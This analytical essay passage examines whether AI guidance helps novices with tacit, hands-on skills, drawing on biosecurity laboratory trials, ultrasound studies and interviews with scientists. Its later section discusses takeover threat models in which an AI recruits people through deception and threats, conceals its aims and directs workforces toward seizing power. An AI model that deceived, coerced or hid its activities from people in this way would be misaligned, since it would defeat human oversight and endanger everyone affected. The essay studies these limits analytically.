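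### The case for and against a tacit barrier

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their work, they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model may be able to put guidance on each into words. On this view, much of the supposed barrier comes from novices having had nobody to ask for advice.

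Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training. He taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and used it to build a bomb. His sources did not cover everything, so he had to choose between methods and deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say this work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

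Breivik's case shows that a determined novice can sometimes manage without a teacher, but not how often, because people who try something similar and fail rarely leave a record. He also had no AI model to help him, so his success isn't direct evidence of what a model would add. And if Danzig was right that chemical recipes are easier to follow than biological ones, success in chemistry is weak evidence that a novice could succeed in biology.

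Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology procedure and judged their guidance accurate. Such conversations can show that a model gives good advice, but not that a novice could use it to carry out the procedure.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work on weapons programmes stresses how know-how depends on teams, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that novices do not know enough to tell whether a model's instructions are right. She adds that even perfect instructions would not give them laboratory skills, or the expertise to adapt a procedure to different water, equipment or reagents. Her example is a Soviet factory that took five years to make its product despite having extensive protocols and on-site help from the original developers.

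She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips, since no one person could dictate unnoticed habits or a team's shared know-how to a model. Her objection is a good reason to doubt that a model could guide someone through a whole weapons programme, but it matters less for a single laboratory task, which one person can often do alone. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of work.

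People also disagree about how much skill simple tasks require. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette can take a lot of skill. A protocol may say to do it gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the molecules in it. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was slightly exaggerated, and that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions. Neither offers measurements, but researchers can test this.

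### Why written tests do not settle it

Models do very well compared with experts on some written tests of practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while the experts averaged about 22%.

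Such a score is evidence that the written record contains troubleshooting knowledge. If these questions required laboratory experience, a model that had learned from text and images should have done badly.

But an expert wrote each question, and had already done part of the work by including all the relevant facts. The café's kitchen hand might tell an AI only that his dough was sticky, not how long he had kneaded it. The AI's reply might include a question about kneading time, but the test doesn't measure whether it would.

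The kitchen hand then has to decide whether to believe the answer, with no correct answer to check it against, and carry out the instructions. A test of the model alone cannot measure how well he would do at either task.

The choice of test also matters. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3-Codex model scored about 44% on questions about laboratory protocols, below an expert baseline of 54%. This test measures the model's own answers, so researchers have to observe novices working in a laboratory to find out what they can do with a model's help.

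### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

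The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which can block answers. The group also got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the study. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups.

They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Each task came with an objective but no instructions, and participants had to pick suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Their only training was in safety, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent participants from getting outside help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

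Three of the five tasks, which the researchers called the core tasks, were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot multiply by itself. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The success rates come from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

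| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four people with AI and five without completed all three. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI on this measure, but with so few successes it could easily have missed one.

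The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant across all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended regularly, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025).

That second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and gives a lower P value for it than a two-sided test. They also compared the groups on several tasks. If AI made no difference to any of four independent tasks, there could be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the faster progress makes it more likely that the help with cells was real.

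The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. A statistical model of progress through each task gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI had some benefit.

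### What the trial could not detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers and the survey respondents both overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

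With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect even a large benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that it helped.

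This is probably the best single estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing that their planned one had too few successes, and five tasks are a small sample for predicting results on a typical task. The upper limit is still useful, because a model that turned most novices into competent technicians would have produced a larger effect.

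The estimate applies only to the conditions of the trial. The participants' work was easier than setting up a laboratory alone, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and they did not have to connect the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas someone working independently could take longer.

### What the novices found difficult

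The pattern of successes suggests that tacit skill was not the main obstacle. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which involves keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. It did not raise the final success rate for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right fragments and reagents. That choice depends largely on explicit knowledge, and the models often got it wrong.

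Participants did not reliably catch those errors. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot judge a model's advice, though a better model might make fewer errors for them to catch.

The internet group's results are evidence against the view that skill passes only from practitioner to learner. More than half of the group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be much harder, because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye. Nearly four-fifths of the group also learned to measure small volumes accurately, although so few people succeeded at first that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks.

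These novices seem to have needed practice more than a mentor. That fits Collins's account of somatic tacit knowledge, since beginners can repeat a movement until a measurement shows they have got it right. The result also supports Olvera's critic, at least for an ordinary solution. The test used a dye, so it does not show whether the same novices could have handled a fragile molecule.

The participants had some indirect contact with practitioners through video. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. A video can show how someone holds a flask or what healthy cells look like, which Collins would class as knowledge that is easier to show than to describe. Viewers can't ask the person in the video questions, but they can replay the difficult parts.

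Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI users probably didn't think less of it just because they were tired of the work.

Some participants may not have used the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, so the models had to rely on their descriptions of what was happening. People who used the models more or uploaded more pictures were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

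Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how useful models are to beginners, and that their own trial may understate what skilled AI users could achieve.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that let researchers watch novices more closely. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at the three-day task of making bacteria produce a particular protein.

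Three of the five people with AI completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had done so. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead by at least two people at the first attempt about a quarter of the time.

The comparison is harder to interpret because participants received expert help. When someone was stuck, an expert gave brief guidance before a second attempt, sometimes by helping to write a better prompt. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore caution against taking the internet group's success at face value. The same caution applies to the AI group, because it had an expert available as well as a model.

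Seven people finished the task, but tests found the protein in samples from only five of them, three with AI and two without. The other two had seen their bacteria grow as expected each day, which was the main sign of success during the work. An AI that relied on their reports would probably have missed the failure.

In early sessions of the pilot, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, expecting beginners to find this easier than text. But the volunteers had trouble placing the camera, and some complained that the AI interrupted too often. They mostly relied on text instead, and the researchers abandoned the approach.

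The AI also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users then complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. To supervise well, a general model needed more than a camera; it also needed knowledge of the equipment and the ability to say something useful at the right moment.

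### Guidance from a live sensor

AI guidance has worked much better in ultrasound, where the instrument continuously sends the software the information it needs. To examine a heart, an operator presses a probe against the patient's chest and adjusts its position and angle until the right view appears. Sonographers normally need considerable training to do this, and much of what they learn is manual skill.

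Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) tested software that estimates from an ultrasound image how the operator should move the probe. It displays an instruction and the image quality, and saves a clip when the quality is high enough. Eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound each scanned 30 patients. Expert readers judged that 98.8% of the 240 examinations were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% to assess the size of the right ventricle.

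Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025) tested AI guidance for lung ultrasound. Health-care workers who were not ultrasound experts scanned 176 patients with the guidance, and experts scanned the same patients without it. About 98% of the non-experts' examinations were of diagnostic quality, which was not significantly different from the experts' rate.

These success rates are far above those for most of the laboratory tasks, but the studies tested something different. Neither study included a group of non-experts who scanned without the software, so the results do not show how much of the success was due to AI. The operators were also used to handling patients, and they used the software only to obtain images, which other people then judged. The results also do not show that the operators could have done as well without the guidance, so they may have been competent only when using the software.

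That would be enough for many delegators. The guidance probably works because the picture changes as soon as a nurse tilts the probe, so the software can correct her while her hand is still in place. She can make dozens of these small corrections in a single examination. She still needs some control of her hand, but she doesn't have to know which detail matters, describe what she sees, or remember, as a sonographer would, which movement produces which view.

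Someone growing cells gets much slower feedback. If he contaminates them on Monday, he may not notice until Wednesday, by which time he has done many other things that could have caused the problem. A photograph taken on Wednesday can show that the cells are dying but not what he did on Monday. An AI could help only if it had been watching on Monday and could recognise the mistake.

LabOS, a system that Cong and colleagues described in 2025, is an attempt to guide laboratory work with AI. A scientist wears smart glasses with a camera, and an AI model compares the video with the protocol and warns of errors. Cong and colleagues report that their largest model detected errors in laboratory work with more than 90% accuracy.

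This accuracy figure measures the model's performance, not what people achieve when they wear the glasses. It also depends on how common errors were in the test. If a novice does 80% of the steps correctly, a system that approves every step is 80% accurate but catches no errors. A delegator would need to know what share of mistakes the system catches, how often it gives false warnings, and whether its warnings come in time to save the experiment.

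A camera also captures less of the relevant information about laboratory work than an ultrasound probe captures about a scan. The nurse is trying to improve the quality of the ultrasound image, and the software receives that image directly. A camera on a pair of glasses can record a hand pressing a plunger, but it may not show whether the hand pressed too hard or whether the liquid was at the right temperature. Additional sensors could supply some of this information.

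### Why scientists leave AI at their desks

People who already have laboratory skills also make little use of AI in physical work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve scientists who work with their hands in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience and primate research. All had heard of tools such as ChatGPT, and five used AI every day, but mainly for programming, planning and writing.

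The reason they mentioned most often was how much they could lose from a mistake. One neuroscientist spends months training a rat and building a device to implant in its brain, and the surgery can take eight hours or more. If he followed bad advice during the operation, he could lose the animal and all that work. He asked how the time AI might save him compared with the time he would lose to an error. For him, even fairly reliable advice might not be worth the risk.

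There were also practical obstacles. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks because of contamination. Wireless signals can interfere with the neuroscientist's recordings. A biochemist has reagents on her gloves, so she carries a laminated protocol that she can spray clean. These problems have little to do with a model's knowledge, and a screen on the wall or a microphone might solve some of them.

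The scientists also doubted that AI could match their judgement. A researcher who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes said she could not get useful help from AI with mechanical faults, because she could not put the robot's movement into words. A model that could watch the robot might do better, since she would not have to describe the movement.

A few scientists had found AI useful for physical jobs outside their specialities. The primate researcher, who often has to build apparatus in the field, asked ChatGPT which tool and blade to use for cutting acrylic. A psychologist nearly cancelled a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card, and used ChatGPT to work through the possible causes. Both were closer to novices at these tasks, but a bad answer would have done little harm and they could soon see whether the advice had worked. These cases suggest that scientists' willingness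 to use AI depends at least as much on the stakes and how easily they can check the advice as on how tacit the skill is.

Hou and colleagues asked the scientists for ideas for a better assistant, and many wanted one that would watch for lapses. The biochemist described a colleague who left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work for weeks. She wanted a system that would notice and sound an alarm in the room where people were working. This would require very little biological expertise. Most of the group preferred an assistant that stayed in the background, and one said that a robot telling her what she had missed "would drive me nuts".

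Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers did not observe the scientists doing their most delicate work. People who agreed to take part were probably more open to AI than average. The interviews are useful mainly because they explain why scientists might not use even a capable model at the bench.

### Newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which novices used models released in 2026 for hands-on laboratory work. The Cambridge trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Some of the failures it recorded, such as incorrect DNA sequences, seem fixable with a better model or specialised software. It is harder to predict whether better answers would help much if the novice can't recognise or describe what has gone wrong.

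In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet on a written exercise about a catastrophic biological scenario. The company did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and it concerns plans written by people with scientific training. It suggests that a model can improve what experts write, but it does not show what novices could do in a laboratory. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps experienced biologists with hands-on work, although they would be more likely than novices to recognise a bad answer.

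Even a clear result would not settle how much AI guidance raises the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports what people said they would conclude if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because such an outbreak would require more than laboratory skill. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, and that the same method could test more experienced people, such as doctoral students.

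## What limits an AI that works through human technicians

In the laboratory trials, AI helped individual people with single tasks. Some forecasts describe an advanced AI with no body directing whole workforces to build factories and robots.

### Forecasts that depend on human hands

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried, even if they were no smarter than people. He imagines a system that can do any work a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Although these systems would have no bodies, he argues that they could earn money, operate robots remotely and recruit human allies through genuine promises, deception and threats. He compares them to a huge population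 of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet.

The comparison overstates the AI's abilities in one respect, because people on another planet would have their own workshops. If a joint on Earth kept failing, an engineer on the other planet could make a similar one and see what went wrong, but Karnofsky's AI would have to get someone else to make it. However, some of what Karnofsky expects from human allies, such as renting property and servers, is work that many people already do for a living. Tacit knowledge would probably matter more once the AI needed new factories.

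*AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes in more detail how an AI might direct people. In mid-2028, a superintelligence called Agent-5 acts as central planner in special economic zones. It uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct workers "in every detail of factory construction", which helps because its designs are generations ahead of existing ones. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

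In *AI 2027*, many of the workers who build the new factories have lost other jobs and come for the high pay. They are therefore inexperienced, and nobody has built such factories before, which is probably the hardest combination for anyone delegating the work. *AI 2027* compares the build-up to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks, but those factories already employed toolmakers and production engineers with a good deal of relevant skill.

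In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage of AI-directed human labour before robot factories that need no people, because this stage requires advances only in the AI's thinking and not in robotics. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones. AI would watch them in real time, advise each one, improve the process and coordinate complicated projects. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Will MacAskill still list this stage first.

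The 2025 paper estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three rough factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their thinking |

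The first factor rests on the assumption that AI can pass on whatever makes the best workers better. In one of the studies behind it, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to three standard deviations, about the best worker in 740, which gives 1.6 times the average. Some of that worker's advantage may come from doing the steps in a better order, which an AI could explain to everyone, but some may come from manual skill, which other people would have to acquire by practice, if they could acquire it at all. The studies measure the gap between workers but not how much of it advice could close.

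The first two factors also probably overlap, since a firm with better workers is likely to be more productive. The third treats a former accountant on a building site as equal to everyone already working there. If advice closed only half the gap between average and top workers, and firms improved by 1.7 times, the low end of the paper's range, the same multiplication would give a fivefold gain. Davidson and Hadshar point out, though, that AI direction might make people better than today's best workers. They describe the paper as a rough research note and say they are uncertain about all these figures. Even a fivefold gain would be enormous, so their argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

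### Limits outside the AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the physical world much more slowly. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits the pace of change. For example, air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

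In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan writes that "Model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful". The gap between models' scores on written tests and the help they gave novices in the laboratory supports this claim.

A technician's skill is one limit outside the AI, because changing the model doesn't make the technician's hands steadier. But a better model might give clearer advice or choose a method that needs less skill. A delegator with money also doesn't have to wait for a whole industry to adapt if a few willing workshops are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against a rapid tenfold rise in the whole economy's output than against a single project. Davidson and Hadshar concede part of this argument when they say that the speed of their first stage will depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

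Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a modest present-day case of AI advising people who work with their hands. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised recommendations for applying pesticide. The farmers know their own fields and can ignore a bad recommendation, but OpenAI still thought it worth sending people to help them use the system.

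*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI similar to past technologies. The point is sound as far as it goes. If the first AI systems to direct technicians do it badly, that will be weak evidence about later ones, because each failure can reveal something that nobody had thought to write down. But some limits could remain, and the reply gives no reason to think that those set by bodily skill would be among the first to disappear.

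Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team found it would be immensely challenging for an AI to cause human extinction, but could not rule it out. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could carry on without people.

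An AI can persuade people to help it, but they must also be able to do the work, which is probably a harder requirement to meet than it sounds. GPT-5's robot laboratory and the bread machine both relied on people to make up for what the machines couldn't do. If that pattern holds more widely, an AI would need human technicians until machines had taken over these unplanned repairs as well as the jobs described in a manual.

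A comment on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, argues that an AI would be in "no hurry" once people had lost control of it. This would make slow physical work less of an obstacle, but the comment assumes that the AI has already won. Before then, delay would give people time to notice what the AI was doing, and any skilled workers it relied on might retire or change jobs.

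### What the AI would need from each kind of technician

These forecasts contain little about who the technicians would be, but the historical cases suggest that this matters a great deal. None of the delegators in those cases was an AI, so applying the cases to an AI requires inference.

Suppose an AI needs someone to build a solid oak dining table. Solid wood swells and shrinks across the grain as the air becomes damper or drier. If the maker screws the top down tightly, the table may look perfect on delivery but split the following winter when the heating comes on. Furniture makers therefore use fixings that let the top move.

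| Who makes the table | What the AI must supply | What it can leave to the technician | How it would notice failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | Every step, practice exercises and a standard for each step | Very little at first | Measurements after each step |
| Someone from a related trade | Whatever differs from their usual work | Handling of tools and materials | Questions before each unfamiliar step, then tests |
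| A furniture maker | The purpose, the requirements and the money | The method | Tests of the table and another maker's opinion |
| Anyone, if the design is new | A plan of experiments and a record of results | Handling, and noticing anything odd | Tests of many versions |

No description will enable a novice to saw to a line, but he can practise and measure his results, as the novices in the laboratory trials did with small volumes of liquid. An AI could have him saw 20 pieces of scrap and check each cut with a square. If the ultrasound studies are a guide, he would do better still with a sensor that gave him corrective feedback while he sawed.

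The AI could also buy timber already cut to size and a jig that holds the drill at the correct angle. This is roughly how novices came to run the calutrons, after experts had got the machines working. But the skill would then come from the timber merchant and the jig maker, and the AI would have to judge their work instead.

A novice's reports are also unreliable. He may say that a joint is tight because he has never felt a tight one. The AI would do better to ask for the width of the gap in millimetres, and to ask before he goes on, because unchecked mistakes add up quickly, as the ten-step calculation shows. He is also unlikely to catch the AI's mistakes, as the novices in Cambridge showed when they ordered the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

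A kitchen fitter can saw and drill well, but he is used to chipboard and similar materials, which hardly move. He will probably screw the oak top down tightly because that has always worked for him, and he won't ask, since he has no reason to think there is a question. The AI will know how wood moves, because any good handbook on furniture explains it, but it will find it harder to realise that the fitter doesn't know.

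A furniture maker standing beside him might see him reach for the wrong screws. An AI could watch for this through a camera, or ask him how he plans to attach each part before he does it. It could also compare what has been written about the two trades and warn him about the differences. Few human delegators have read widely about both, so an AI's advantage over them may be greatest with technicians like him.

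That advantage disappears if nobody has written the difference down. The Glasgow physicists were skilled at closely related measurements and still didn't know how short the thread should be. An AI with only the documents would then be no better placed to help than the middle men who failed Collins's laser builders. It might also discover the problem late, because the finished table looks sound. The AI could have a sample kept in a hot, dry room for a few weeks, but somebody would have to judge whether that was a fair substitute for a winter in a heated house.

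If the AI hires a furniture maker, it can give her just the size, budget and deadline, because she will choose the right fixings without being told. Detailed instructions might even hinder her if they specified more accuracy than the job needed, as the laser builders' electrode equations did. The "hands-on manager" of *AI 2027* would therefore be more useful to a novice than to her.

The AI still has to pick the right person, and it could do this better than most human delegators. It could look up how well tables from hundreds of makers had lasted, whereas Asahara had only a few followers' qualifications to go on. This would work for dining tables, which have many past customers, but not for a task that only a handful of people have ever done.

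The AI also has to keep the technician willing to do the work. A reader's comment on the Forethought podcast argues that a superintelligent system could find out what resources it takes to make a table without dealing with the carpenter, but would find it much harder to learn what people want and what they would accept in payment. The claim about wants and payment seems right, but the claim about resources may be too optimistic, because a carpenter can have useful habits that she is unaware of, like the laboratory technician whose late timer improved her experiments.

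Finally, the AI needs the technician to report problems honestly. Soviet scientists falsified results to protect themselves, and workers recruited by an AI through threats, as Karnofsky imagines, might do the same. Deceived workers would lack information they need to foresee problems. For example, a furniture maker who doesn't know that a table will stand next to a radiator can't warn anybody that it is likely to split.

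Constant monitoring could make technicians less honest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity might mean less freedom. Skilled practitioners usually have the most choice of employer, so they may be the first to leave if they have to wear a camera all day.

### Work that nobody has done before

Suppose the table depends on a new kind of glue. No practitioner has used it, and no one has recorded how it fails. The AI and the technicians would have to learn by trial, as the inventors of the laser did. The technicians' experience with other glues would help, but they would also have to find out which of their habits still worked.

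The factories in *AI 2027* face this limit because Agent-5 has never seen a design that is generations ahead being built. A superintelligent system might understand its own design far better than the laser's inventors understood theirs, and so make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to find out which mistakes it had made.

Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the trials themselves. Suppose each version of the glue takes a week to cure and test, a human team needs three days to plan the next version, and the work takes 50 rounds. The team would finish in 500 days. An AI that planned instantly but chose no better trials would finish in 350. If it also chose trials well enough to need only 20 rounds, it would finish in 140. Most of the time saved would come from choosing better trials.

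In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's copies collectively experience a century in six months, about 200 times the normal rate. At that speed, a week spent waiting for glue to cure would allow nearly four years of thought. This would surely improve the next trial, but the AI would eventually run out of useful conclusions to draw from the last one. A similar limit applies to software research in the scenario. An earlier system runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, but it speeds up progress only about 50-fold because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments.

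The AI could also run trials side by side. Ten workshops could test 50 versions in five weeks, although each would have to start its version without knowing the results of the other nine in that round. This works best when the result is quick and obvious, as it was with GPT-5's glowing protein, but nobody can tell in a week whether a glue will last 20 years.

### How an AI differs from a human delegator

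An AI has some advantages over a human in the same position. It can follow many workshops at once, keep a record of everything they report and give the hundredth technician as much attention as the first. Unlike a middleman who passes on the details and leaves, it could keep helping until the work succeeded. After a few years it might have seen more failures than any practitioner.

Working with many sites would help an AI discover habits that nobody had noticed. If leaving joints in the clamps overnight raised the share of sound ones from 50% to 70%, the AI would need about 90 joints clamped overnight and 90 that weren't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A workshop that made one joint a day would take six months to supply them, but 20 such workshops would take nine days.

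An AI would probably also be good at coordinating specialists, a skill Sims called transactional knowledge. By following every workshop, it could see how a change in one would affect the others, as long as somebody reported the change or a camera recorded it.

The AI's limited perception is harder to overcome. A furniture maker may notice from a board's weight or feel that it is damp, though it looks the same as a dry one on camera. A cheap meter would give the AI the same information, but only if it thought to ask for a reading. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as able to manage with "a very small amount of information". A very capable system might well realise that it needed the meter, but it could not tell from the picture alone which board was damp.

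A shortage of data may also delay the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe. They say physical tasks will be harder to automate than office work, partly because there are far fewer records of how people do them and new records are expensive to collect. The same shortage would affect an AI advising manual workers. Data from the workers' sensors would eventually fill the gap, but the AI's early advice would rely mostly on what people had written down, so it would be weakest where the skill was tacit.

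One AI directing many workshops could also repeat the same mistake in all of them. If it told a hundred workshops to screw their tabletops down tightly, tables in all of them might split that winter. A hundred human supervisors would make different mistakes, so some of their tables would survive. The AI could reduce this risk by trying a new instruction in a few workshops first, though it would have to wait for the results.

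Technicians who each take instructions through an earpiece might also learn less from one another, because they have less reason to watch or question the person at the next bench. Soviet laboratories suffered when the authorities restricted that sort of contact. An AI could pass on whatever it noticed one technician doing well, but it could not pass on a habit that neither of them had noticed. It might therefore get better results by putting a novice beside a furniture maker for a month than by instructing each of them separately.
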